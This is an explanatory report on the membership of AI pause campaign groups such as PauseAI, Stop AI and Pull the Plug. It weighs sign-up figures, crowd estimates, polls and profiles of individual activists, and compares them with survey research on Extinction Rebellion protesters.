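# Who joins AI pause movements and why

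## The groups calling for a pause and the evidence about their members

The AI pause movement consists of the groups and individuals who campaign publicly for a temporary or permanent halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. It began in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking companies to pause this work. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed it, according to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). The campaign groups that followed ask people to do more than sign a letter, and there is little reliable information about who joins them.

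These groups target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. The term excludes most of what people call AI. PauseAI's *FAQ*, which dates from the days of GPT-4, says that almost all existing AI would stay legal under the group's proposal. It also says that the group was worried about later systems and did not consider the models available then an existential threat.

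The groups calling for a pause are most afraid of extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. ("Existential risk" also includes a permanent loss of human control.) The usual argument is that a system far more capable than people could destroy them while pursuing goals that don't match theirs. Experts disagree widely about the odds. PauseAI cites an average estimate of 30% among AI safety researchers, with a range of 2% to 97%, and a median of 5% among AI researchers in general. It rightly notes that each field attracts people already inclined toward one view of the risk.

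Adherents of effective altruism (EA) try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and they have long treated AI risk as a priority. EA donors fund much of the research on AI safety, and pause activists recruit, argue and ask for money on EA websites.

### The groups and what they ask

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. An international body, led by chief executive Maxime Fournes, coordinates national groups that run their own local chapters. PauseAI's joining page invites people to give five minutes (sharing posts), an hour (flyers, letters), five hours (a protest, a meeting with a politician) or five days a week. Regular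 roles, such as editing video or welcoming newcomers, take two to five hours a week for three months. The organisers are especially keen on emails to politicians, which PauseAI's *Take action* calls "completely overpowered", gamers' slang for unfairly strong. PauseAI does not allow its members to do anything illegal.

PauseAI counts anyone who fills in its sign-up form as a member. In a one-to-one call, an existing volunteer then asks the newcomer to act in a local group, start one or join a team. PauseAI counts newcomers as volunteers only after they find a team and sign an agreement. A "member" may therefore be only a follower, meaning someone who subscribes to a newsletter, chat server or social media account and may never act. For the other groups, a looser definition of "volunteer" fits better, covering anyone who has given time at least once. The core group is the much smaller set of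 people, paid or unpaid, who do the regular organising.

PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI, and two PauseAI organisers, da Rui and Fournes, stress that it has a different leadership team and approach. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and once worked on wild animal welfare, leads it from Berkeley. The group asks its supporters to do a good deal of lobbying. Its *PauseCon US* advertised an April 2026 gathering in Washington with a day of training, then meetings with congressional offices and a protest outside the Capitol. People who could not travel could phone, email, donate or join a local group. *Local Group Leader*, a notice on an EA opportunities board, advertises an unpaid role for experienced organisers, who would recruit volunteers and collect petition signatures.

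Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and wanted to break the law in protest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, and the pair started their own group in 2024. Stop AI's written proposal calls on governments to ban general-purpose AI permanently and destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4. It would also limit the training of any neural network to 10^12 arithmetic operations, which a modern laptop can perform in seconds. Taken literally, the plan would phase out most of today's AI.

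The same document says that small groups of members should repeatedly barricade the entrances of AI companies, without violence, until 3.5% of the US population is protesting. "[O]ur criminal records doesn't matter if we're all dead," it adds. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from the AI politics newsletter Transformer, reports that in February 2025 police arrested three members for blocking OpenAI's doors. Both founders were no longer in the group by the end of that year. The remaining organisers talk more about surveillance, job loss and other present harms, and Morgan found them anxious to keep the message from being "all doom".

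Stop the AI Race has the narrowest demand of the groups. It wants the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. It mainly asks supporters to march. The novelist Robin Sloan marched in San Francisco in July 2026, and writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

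Two other organisations draw on some of the same people. ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture. Its staff lobby legislators directly, and it holds no demonstrations. ControlAI's *Take Action* gives supporters a tool for emailing their member of parliament in "less than a minute", and its *Ways to take action* lists further requests, including circulating petitions and organising local meetups. Ben and Severin, two outreach volunteers who were then running sessions on PauseAI's chat server, compared the groups for readers of the EA Forum in 2025. They found ControlAI's strategy the most convincing but thought PauseAI was best able to absorb new people.

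Pull the Plug is a newer British group, set up at the end of 2025 by Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Its *About Us* calls for citizens' assemblies, juries of ordinary people whose decisions on AI would bind the government. This is not strictly a demand for a pause, because an assembly could decide to let AI development continue. People who signed up for its December 2026 march could offer to plan actions, take part in them, raise funds, make art or run an event at their university.

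All these groups overlap. Stop AI's organisers take advice from members of Extinction Rebellion and joined a Stop the AI Race protest in March 2026. PauseAI's British group and Pull the Plug marched together in London that February. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that Pull the Plug marched again in December, this time with Extinction Rebellion. A description of "the protesters" at such a march therefore covers members of several groups, as well as people who belong to none.

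### How much the evidence can bear

Most of what outsiders can read about these people comes from reporters, who need something newsworthy to write about. Morgan sought out Reichstadter after he had spent 30 days without food outside Anthropic's headquarters. Much of her profile concerns Kirchner, who allegedly struck a colleague, disappeared and was still missing months later. Goldman wrote about PauseAI and Stop AI because someone had tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Huck's long feature *The people fighting back against an AI future* (2026) opens with Laiba Rehman, a student who has put her degree on hold because she believes AI could wipe out humanity within two years. These accounts may be accurate, but an article will rarely lead with a volunteer who sends six emails, hands out flyers one Saturday and is back at work on Monday. Spokespeople also give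 interviews far more often than other members do.

Now and then a reporter just walks through a crowd. At the London march of February 2026 the writer of Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* talked to a musician, a trio of picture-book authors and illustrators, and a man with a master's degree in computational intelligence. Those asked about that week's big AI news, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, had not been following it. This is better evidence about ordinary marchers than any profile, though a handful of conversations is not a sample. (Transformer's publisher also takes money from the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, and the newsletter discloses this.)

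Activists also write about themselves, mostly on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site where people have long debated AI risk. Their posts can be franker than press releases. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, someone who helped bring people to a Stop the AI Race march admits to not knowing why those people came, when they had mostly stayed away from earlier protests such as PauseAI's. But these writers address people like themselves. *You should come to the AI protest* even reassures readers who would be protesting against their own employer. An illustrator who came with Pull the Plug is unlikely to post on either site, so a reader who relied on these posts would probably think the protesters were more technical and closer to EA than they are.

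Only the groups themselves can count their sign-ups, chapters and volunteers, and they often publish the counts when they need money. Da Rui and Fournes described PauseAI's 2026 record in a post meant, by its own account, to show that funding the group is among the best-value ways to reduce AI risk. In the discussion, Fournes mentioned a donation that should keep the group going for two more months. The figures may still be accurate, but it is worth checking what each one counts. Three figures for the February march in London differ but could all be right. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 people, Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug gave 500 for the whole day, including the assembly that followed.

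Groups can also have an incentive to understate their membership. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI said that the suspect had never been a member, although he had been on its public chat server for two years and had posted 34 messages. Elmore added that the suspect had gone no further in the onboarding process. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but a group has good reason to define membership narrowly after such an attack and more broadly when it is seeking funding.

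Opinion polls have far larger samples, but they identify sympathisers, who agree with the demand for a pause whether or not they have heard of the groups. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports a survey by the EA research group Rethink in which 59% of 2,407 paid online respondents in the United States supported the public letters of 2023. Agreeing takes little effort, and even people who want to protest often don't. In a general survey of more than 23,000 Americans in spring 2026, 16% had taken part in a protest and another 28% said they would like to, as Fisher reports in *Protest in Trump's America* (2026).

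A participant survey, in which researchers sample people at a protest and ask who they are and why they came, would settle many of these doubts. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a participant survey or an academic interview study of AI pause activists. Searches of the web, the news and preprints returned neither. A thesis may exist, or there may be relevant material in the reports of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements.

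The closest academic work does not study members of these groups. *Why They're Worried* (2023) interviewed experts who signed the pause letter. It thanks 27 interviewees by name, including the computer scientists Andrew Barto and Moshe Vardi, and its questions include whether a moratorium is necessary and whether it will happen. These eminent signatories' reasons may have little in common with those of people who give up weekends to campaign for a pause. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with AI safety professionals. Its author warns that the sample is not necessarily representative, partly because it favoured people who were easy to track down.

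Researchers have used better methods to survey Extinction Rebellion's protests. CECE, a research centre at American University in Washington directed by the sociologist Fisher, has also surveyed marches. For its study *The People's March 2025*, nine people collected 453 completed questionnaires from a crowd in the city, a response rate of 88%. At a later march, CECE sampled 348 protesters at random across the crowd. In a similar study, it asked about motives, earlier civic engagement, political beliefs and demographics.

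A version of the survey for pause activists would need those questions and several more. Researchers would need to ask which group, if any, brought respondents to the event and how they first heard of it. They would also need to ask whether respondents work or have worked in AI, whether they consider themselves effective altruists, and whether extinction worries them more than jobs, art or the environment. Other questions would cover what else respondents have done for the cause in the past month and whether they would risk arrest for it.

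Rallies for a pause are now big enough for a useful sample survey. PauseAI's rally of 21 November 2026 drew around 1,000 people, according to Mills, and a random sample of 300 of them would be enough to estimate any percentage to within about five points. At a smaller protest, like the one of about two dozen people that Torrez describes in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), a researcher could survey everyone.

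A survey in the street would still miss people who only send emails from home and everyone who has quit. To reach them, researchers would have to start from the groups' sign-up lists and contact the same people again a year later. They would not learn much from the lists alone. PauseAI asks newcomers where they are from and how they can help. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug asked people signing up for the December march for a name, an email address and a postcode, and offered a choice of tasks and of blocs to march with, such as climate, student or trade union. Neither group lists a question about age, occupation or reasons for joining.

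## How many people are active, and how many only follow

The groups publish some totals, which vary enormously because they measure different things. Well over 100 million Americans think AI is developing too fast, about 1,000 people came to PauseAI's largest rally so far, and PauseAI US has three employees.

In November, Gates compiled an overview of the campaign groups (*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, 2026). Gates had earlier founded one of them, Humans in Control. The organisations wrote most of the entries themselves, and Gates warns that nobody has independently verified their claims.

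### Sympathisers, followers and sign-ups

In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In its poll, 64% of US adults took that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The 64% represents about 170 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. Not all of them are sympathisers in the strict sense, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want only better laws. But even if only one in ten supported a pause, that would be 17 million people.

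The number of followers is far smaller. In a fundraising post from around June 2026, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI has "thousands of supporters and volunteers". That phrase covers both people who do regular work and people who may only read a newsletter. Commenting on the post, someone from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, recalled from memory that ControlAI's newsletter had about 100,000 subscribers. If that figure is even roughly right, the newsletter has one of the largest audiences of any of these groups.

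PauseAI's Discord server is much smaller, with "over 1500" people according to PauseAI's page about its teams. The page was online in February 2026, but the figure is undated and may go back to 2024. It also includes everyone on the server, even people who joined to look around and never came back.

By far the largest sign-up figure dates from September 2026. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, an article in a local London newspaper, Foot (2026) reported that "tens of thousands" of people had signed up to PauseAI UK within days. AI agents hacking companies had been in the news, as had Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. The figure is hard to interpret because Foot gives no source for it and doesn't say whether these people had joined a mailing list, signed a petition or offered to help.

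### Volunteers, members and staff

Da Rui and Fournes report that about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI in mid-2026, which would be 2,400 a year if that rate held. That averages at most about 13 applicants a month for each of its fifteen or more national groups. Their post doesn't give the share of applicants who go on to do anything.

PauseAI didn't know how many people took part in its campaigns until 2026, when it introduced Activoice, a tool that helps people send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. Activoice produced PauseAI's first real participation figures. Twelve chapters joined its first internationally coordinated campaign, which was about an AI summit in India. Supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries and added thousands of signatures to a petition. These totals count emails and signatures rather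 than people, and one supporter can easily send several emails.

The most informative numbers come from the French chapter, which has more than 100 paying members. Paying is a better sign of commitment than filling in a form. During a campaign about AI and jobs, the chapter's supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. If each person sent one or two, there were several times as many senders as paying members.

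Attendance at PauseCon Brussels, PauseAI's training event for organisers, gives some idea of the size of the core group. About 80 people from fifteen countries came in February 2026, an average of about five per country. Some regular organisers presumably stayed at home, and not everyone who came was experienced: one software developer commented that they had discovered PauseAI only the month before.

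Very few people are paid to campaign for a pause. Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, said in the same discussion that the organisation had three employees: himself, Elmore and Felix de Simone. PauseAI, the international body, had enough money for two contractors before its 2025 conference. It now has a paid executive team and several country organisers, and its French chapter employs its own staff. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023, which is little by the standards of professional campaigning. Pull the Plug names five people on its team page, with jobs ranging from fundraising to running the YouTube channel.

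Counting only paid staff would leave out some of the most active people. Fournes worked full-time for PauseAI without pay for two years before he became its chief executive, and a full-time volunteer helps set up local groups in Germany. PauseAI describes itself as "almost exclusively" volunteers, which is probably fair.

### The size of the crowds

Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023. Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, came to the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office later that year.

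By 28 February 2026, a London march could attract hundreds of people. Figures for that day from PauseAI, Transformer and Pull the Plug range from 300 to 500. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Evans (2026), who went to make fun of the marchers, describes a group of 100 activists at the opening rally. That is compatible with 300 at the peak, since people often join a march late. Some coverage reported "thousands", which is inconsistent with every account by people who were there.

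The best estimate for the February march is therefore around 300 people, though not all of them came to demand a pause. PauseAI organised the march with groups that campaign about the present harms of AI, and the marchers had various concerns.

The rally of 21 November 2026 was clearly bigger, but how much bigger is less certain. Mills gives a crowd of around 1,000 without explaining who counted it. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, reports nearly a thousand. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, filed from London by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports only "hundreds". A crowd of 900 would be consistent with all three, so 1,000 is best treated as a round number near the top of the plausible range.

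Even so, attendance roughly tripled in nine months. The number of people PauseAI itself drew may have grown faster, because it had shared the February march with Pull the Plug and others. Two weeks after the November rally, Pull the Plug's march with Extinction Rebellion again drew hundreds, according to Mills. Some people presumably went to both, so adding the two crowds would count them twice.

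Miller describes the growth as "an exponential curve". A list of record crowds tends to look like that because it leaves out every protest that didn't set one. For example, the 2026 Dreamforce rally drew two dozen people, which would not have been a remarkable crowd in 2024.

American turnout is harder to assess. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers one rally in a nationwide protest on 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners for that day, including Stop the AI Race as well as National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. The demand was close to a pause, so those who walked out were taking part in the pause movement in a broad sense. But we would learn very little about how many people Stop the AI Race can mobilise by counting a nurse who came because of her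 union.

Pictures don't help much in estimating how many people are active either. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentions AI-generated coverage of the March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office, illustrated with a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone.

### From sympathy to a march

Every movement has far more sympathisers than activists. In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), the Dutch researchers Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema measured at what point sympathisers drop out instead of becoming active. They interviewed people before and after an October 1983 demonstration in The Hague, where about half a million people protested against the stationing of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands.

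The model has four steps. A person must first sympathise with the movement. Then a call to take part has to reach them, through a leaflet, a newspaper or a friend. Next they have to want to take part, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose. Finally they have to overcome whatever gets in the way on the day, such as illness or work.

| Step | Share of the people left who take it | People left out of 100 |
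|---|---|---|
| Sympathises with the movement | three quarters | 75 |
| Receives a call to take part | three quarters | 56 |
| Wants to go | one sixth | 9 |
| Goes | one third | 3 |

The largest drop came at the third step, because most sympathisers knew about the demonstration but did not want to go. This was so even though the protest was extremely successful and had churches, trade unions and political parties helping to bring people out.

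PauseAI UK's figures allow a rough comparison. "Tens of thousands" of sign-ups in September should mean at least 20,000. If 1,000 people marched in November, the ratio is:

1,000 marchers ÷ 20,000 sign-ups = 0.05, or 5%

The share would be lower if the list were longer or the crowd smaller. In the Dutch study, one sixth of the people the campaign reached wanted to go, and one third of those did, so one in 18 (5.6%) of the people reached went.

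The marchers and the sign-ups in the British ratio are not all the same people. Some marchers had been campaigning long before September, and others had probably never signed up to anything. The list must also include people who live far from London, and it may have grown between September and November. So the share of September's sign-ups who marched is probably well under 5%. That is a little disappointing, because someone who has already signed up should be more likely to march than a Dutch person who had only seen a poster.

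Even so, most of the difference between the two movements arises before people sign up. Britain has about 55 million adults. On these figures, about one in 2,750 signed up and one in 55,000 marched, whereas about one in 30 of the people in the Dutch study marched. If concern about AI is as common in Britain as in the United States, very few of the people who share it have even given PauseAI an email address. The rest either haven't been asked to do anything, or have heard the request and don't care enough to respond.

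### Why support rarely becomes membership

Wiblin (2026) works at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that it "isn't yet extremely important to them". The commenter from CeSIA agrees that the issue is very rarely on people's minds.

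When an Australian volunteer first met a politician's staff, they claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found that implausible because polls showed public concern about AI, but later concluded that people can worry about AI without contacting their politicians.

The events of September 2026 are a reasonable test of this explanation. PauseAI UK had been asking for the same thing for three years, and it did not suddenly gain hundreds of new organisers that month, but the news changed. If Foot's figure is even roughly right, PauseAI UK gained more sign-ups in days than all of PauseAI would have received in volunteer applications over several years at the mid-2026 rate. Low priority therefore seems to be a large part of why so few people had signed up before.

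Some people may care a great deal about AI but do nothing because protest seems pointless. Wiblin's article is for people who feel powerless, and da Rui and Fournes argue that many people don't act because they believe nobody can stop AI. A poll that asked only how important the issue was would not identify these people.

The ease of signing up online explains a different part of the gap. Entering an email address after reading an alarming article takes little effort, so a list can grow a hundredfold while the number of people prepared to spend a Saturday marching only triples. Fournes made a similar point when he described newsletter subscriptions and signatures as the top layer of support, with PauseAI trying to build the layer beneath. But this can't explain why most sympathisers never sign up. If anything, it makes that more puzzling, since the easiest actions take less than a minute.

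PauseAI says it is limited by a shortage of organisers, not of willing people. Da Rui and Fournes write that "newcomers are already arriving faster than we can take them in," although they add that some chapters have room.

Turning a willing person into a useful volunteer takes a lot of work. To start a local group in Germany, a full-time volunteer plans the first event with residents, travels to their city and helps them hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if its leader leaves. Elsewhere, groups sometimes collapsed because one or two people moved away or got busy. The Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and went into the first meeting badly prepared. The chapter now shares sample emails, and an experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting.

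If the one-to-one call with each newcomer takes half an hour, calling 200 applicants a month would take 100 hours, which a small team of volunteers could manage. Before September, any serious bottleneck was therefore probably in training people and finding them something to do. But calling September's 20,000 sign-ups would have taken 10,000 hours, or more than five people working full-time for a year, so PauseAI UK could not have called them all.

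This explanation also suits a group that is asking for money. Da Rui and Fournes wanted about $1 million a year to carry out their growth plan, compared with $300,000 to survive. Gates agrees that funders have neglected grassroots groups, and adds that a group short of money may be less ambitious than it could be. They may well be right, but the post gives no figure for how many applicants are waiting for a call or gave up before they got one. PauseAI UK could get better evidence by phoning a random half of its new sign-ups and checking whether more of them came to the next march than those it didn't phone.

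The commenter from CeSIA suggested that people may agree with PauseAI but not want to be associated with it. CeSIA's survey had found French support for slowing down or pausing AI. Yet a statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute had attracted much more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and ControlAI also seemed better at getting the public to sign up. The commenter took this as a sign of PauseAI's low reputation, and wondered whether people respect research organisations more than campaigners, but still thought PauseAI was well worth funding.

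Fournes replied that the critic was confusing reputation with reach. He noted that the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 and that ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's. He conceded that prominent experts such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle ground, which reduces the support the public can see.

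Fournes has the better case about the general public. In 2024 the Institute spent about 85 times PauseAI's average of roughly $200,000 a year. Much of the Institute's money went on other things, but the gap could easily explain why more people heard about one statement than the other. If tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK in a few days, its name can't have put them off much.

Reputation probably matters more among people who already work on AI safety. Another commenter complained that Elmore had repeatedly made personal attacks on social media. They refused to donate to PauseAI US while she was there, or to the international PauseAI while it shared the name and, in their view, played down how closely the two had been linked. A third person had spent a while reading Elmore's posts, liked many of them and was still considering a donation.

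## Ages, professions and earlier experience of activists

In a fundraising appeal before Christmas 2025, PauseAI described its volunteers as "students, professionals, parents". This is surely accurate, but it would also describe almost any campaign's volunteers. Without a participant survey, nobody can say what share of PauseAI's volunteers are students or parents.

### Individual activists

The table below covers 19 activists whose age, occupation, education or earlier campaigning is public. It omits Elmore, Fournes and Miller, who head the main PauseAI organisations. The cases came from reports and posts about the movement, two web searches and one news search. The news search looked specifically for teachers, retired people, students and developers, so the cases can show that such people joined but not how common they are.

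Seven of the 19 founded, lead or represent a group. *Pause before you leap* (2026), in the IIT Madras magazine Shaastra, describes Meindertsma as an engineer. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), Benjamin Schmidt, who helps lead PauseAI's German chapter, studied computer science and later gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. Two founders of PauseAI Australia introduced themselves in comments on the post by da Rui and Fournes. One is a maths teacher who reported having "no technical skills and no capital". The other works in IT automation and spent six hours on a first email to a politician.

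The other twelve seem to be ordinary volunteers and protesters. Two attended a London protest of about 20 people in May 2024, which Gordon (2024) covered for TIME in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*. Two others took unusual risks. Elliot Callender was ten days into a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters when Pho (2026) wrote about him in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. Wynd Kaufmyn began a seven-day jail sentence in August 2026 after she and other Stop AI members locked the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

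The leaders come first in the table. The country listed is where the person campaigns, and a dash means the searches did not find that detail.

| Person and role | Age | Occupation, education or earlier activism | Country | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joep Meindertsma, founder of PauseAI | – | Engineer and entrepreneur | Netherlands | Shaastra |
| Benjamin Schmidt, co-leader of PauseAI Germany | 30 | Left a doctorate in bioinformatics | Germany | Walsroder Zeitung |
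| Co-founder of PauseAI Australia | – | Maths teacher | Australia | Comment on da Rui and Fournes |
| Co-founder of PauseAI Australia | – | IT automation; no earlier advocacy | Australia | Comment on da Rui and Fournes |
| Representative of another PauseAI chapter | – | Climate campaigning | – | Comment on da Rui and Fournes |
| Harry Atkinson, co-founder of Pull the Plug | – | Former story editor in film | UK | Pull the Plug |
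| Frieda Lurken, co-founder of Pull the Plug | – | Co-founded Extinction Rebellion | UK | Pull the Plug |
| Laiba Rehman, PauseAI volunteer | – | Astrophysics student, studies on hold | UK | Huck |
| Gideon Futerman, speaker at a PauseAI protest | – | Oxford undergraduate | UK | Gordon |
| Tara Steele, PauseAI protester | – | Freelance writer | UK | Gordon |
| Wynd Kaufmyn, Stop AI member | 69 | Retired teacher | US | International Business Times UK |
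| Elliot Callender, hunger striker | 22 | – | US | Pho |
| Robin Sloan, Stop the AI Race marcher | – | Novelist | US | Sloan |
| Marcher, London, February 2026 | – | Musician | UK | Transformer |
| Three marchers, London, February 2026 | – | Picture-book authors and illustrators | UK | Transformer |
| Marcher, London, February 2026 | – | Master's in computational intelligence | UK | Transformer |
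| Participant in PauseCon Brussels | – | Software developer | – | Comment on da Rui and Fournes |

Three ages out of 19 are too few for a meaningful average, especially since two belong to people who made the news for going to jail or on hunger strike.

Seven of the 19 activists, a surprisingly large share, write, make art or music, or used to work in film. But one reporter met four of the seven while walking through the joint march of February 2026. A rally that only demanded a pause might well have attracted fewer creative workers.

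Some AI activists may not want a pause. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 to protest against AI. It is not clear that they wanted a pause, so the table leaves them out. It also leaves out two people from Shaastra's article, the AI researcher Marion Meyers and Simone Robutti of the Tech Workers Coalition, who want companies to build AI differently. Huck's feature covers scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren, but its subject is resistance to AI in general.

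There is less evidence about parents. Someone replying on PauseAI's behalf to comments on da Rui and Fournes wrote that the engaged volunteers they know keep their children's lives constantly in mind. PauseAI also says it often hears from volunteers who work in law and risk management. These impressions come from people who have met many volunteers, so they are more useful than a single profile, but a group that wants to look mainstream has a reason to mention its parents and lawyers first.

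We know more about where activists are than about anything else, because the groups announce their chapters. Protests took place in thirteen countries on the day Gordon wrote about, including Brazil, Norway and the United States. Most of the national groups that PauseAI names are European, and in mid-2026 it had no organised presence in Asia. PauseAI has not published membership figures for most of these groups. The table can't show how many activists each country has either, since ten of its 19 people are in Britain, mainly because reporters wrote in English about marches in London.

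At least four of the 19 have been to university, and the two teachers almost certainly have too, but the education of the rest is unknown. Gender and ethnicity are also unknown. A percentage of men and women based on the names in the table would describe only the people reporters chose to interview.

### Newcomers and experienced campaigners

PauseAI says most of its early volunteers were new to organising and advocacy. The Australian IT worker, for example, said, "This is my first time doing advocacy, and I feel unsuited". By the time PauseAI held its first training conference in 2025, some volunteers had met policymakers, while others still found it awkward to talk about AI risk with their families.

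PauseAI gives no figure for how many of its early volunteers were "new to organising". The phrase could describe someone who has marched against a war and signed dozens of petitions but never run a meeting or recruited anyone, so it doesn't mean that most early volunteers had never been to a protest.

Other activists came from climate campaigns. A director of PauseAI Australia described how this experience helped one of them, who represents a national chapter of PauseAI. At a meeting of chapter representatives, the director shared a volunteer's proposal for ethical investment guidelines that would consider how much a company adds to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, the representative warned that the industry could set up a sham body to regulate itself, and gave examples from greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are.

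Climate campaigners, including Lurken, have also started their own groups. According to KQED, the founders of Irreplaceable, which organised the American walkout of October 2026, include several climate activists, as well as leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. Even so, only about two dozen people came to its rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, one of 50 places where supporters walked out that day.

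PauseAI's claim is compatible with this because it is about the people who joined first. Pull the Plug came more than two years later, and Irreplaceable launched only in August 2026. PauseAI itself began hiring an executive team in December 2025 and looked for people who had built movements before. The campaigns' leaders are therefore probably more experienced than in 2023, but the people attending may not be, since many presumably signed up after the alarming news of September 2026.

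The link with animal campaigns is much weaker. Elmore previously worked on wild animal welfare, but that doesn't show that many animal campaigners have joined.

### How sympathisers compare

We know more about sympathisers than about activists, because pollsters routinely ask for age and sex. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about the AI pause proposed in an open letter that spring. Because the respondents came from an online panel, Rethink Priorities estimated the opinions of each demographic group and weighted the groups by their share of the US population. It estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose one, with the rest neutral or unsure.

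Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents in every group that Rethink Priorities looked at. Women were more supportive than men, and men were about one and a half times as likely to be opposed. The oldest respondents were the most supportive age group. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of a federal agency to regulate AI, but party made no clear difference to support for a pause.

The most supportive groups were not the most convinced by the usual argument for a pause. The older respondents were, the less likely they were to see any chance of AI causing human extinction. Older people and women were also more likely to doubt that AI would become more intelligent than humans. Many sympathisers may therefore want a pause for very different reasons from PauseAI's, and might be more comfortable at a protest about jobs or surveillance.

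This conclusion rests on averages for whole groups, so the women who supported a pause could still be the same women who feared extinction. Individuals who thought extinction was more likely within 50 years were more supportive of a pause, as were those who worried more about AI or expected more harm from it.

The poll is also more than three years old. When Rethink Priorities ran it, PauseAI had not yet held its first protest, and 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all. The AP-NORC poll suggests that opinion has since become more negative. The differences by age and sex may have changed too, so a 2025 or 2026 poll with similar breakdowns would be a better guide to today's sympathisers.

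The best-known activists may not be typical of the movement. Several of them come from software, a mostly male profession, or from neighbouring fields, which might suggest that activists are younger and more often male than sympathisers. But a movement that also recruits through climate groups could easily have more women than men, as Extinction Rebellion's protests do.

### Surveys of Extinction Rebellion

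In early 2019, people knew as little about Extinction Rebellion's members as they now know about pause activists. Newspapers had profiled retired people, former police officers and family doctors as "ordinary" rebels, but nobody knew how typical they were. Saunders, Doherty and Hayes (2020) investigated this in *A New Climate Movement?*.

The survey covered the group's two big London protests of that year, in April and October, when activists blocked roads and bridges. Interviewers spoke briefly to every fifth protester they approached, 303 people in all. They also handed out about 1,600 leaflets with a link to a longer online questionnaire, which 232 people completed (14.6%). Because almost everyone agreed to the short interview (in October only 12 people refused), the researchers could use the interviews to see what kind of people had not filled in the questionnaire.

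*Who Participated in the Big One?* (Saunders, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) describes how a larger team used a similar method at the Big One, a lawful, family-friendly demonstration that lasted four days in April 2023. The team conducted 480 interviews and received 611 online responses, equal to about 20% of the leaflets handed out. They weighted the online responses to match the interviewees.

| | April and October 2019 | April 2023 |
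|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 41 | 46.5 (people interviewed) |
| Aged under 25 | 20% | 11% |
| Women | 65% in April, 57% in October | 56% |
| Have a degree or are studying for one | 86% | 85% |
| Have a postgraduate degree | 35% | 36% |
| Had never demonstrated before | 10% (on any issue) | 18% (on climate change) |

Newspapers were partly right to call the Extinction Rebellion activists of 2019 ordinary, since many had little experience of protest. Half had been on five demonstrations or fewer in their lives, compared with about a third of people on British climate marches ten years earlier. But 86% had a degree or were studying for one, roughly twice the share of British adults of working age, and about two-thirds called themselves middle class.

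A future survey of pause activists would probably find that most of them have degrees, even though PauseAI's appeal also calls its volunteers "everyday people". Extinction Rebellion deliberately tried to recruit beyond the usual environmentalists and still drew a highly educated crowd.

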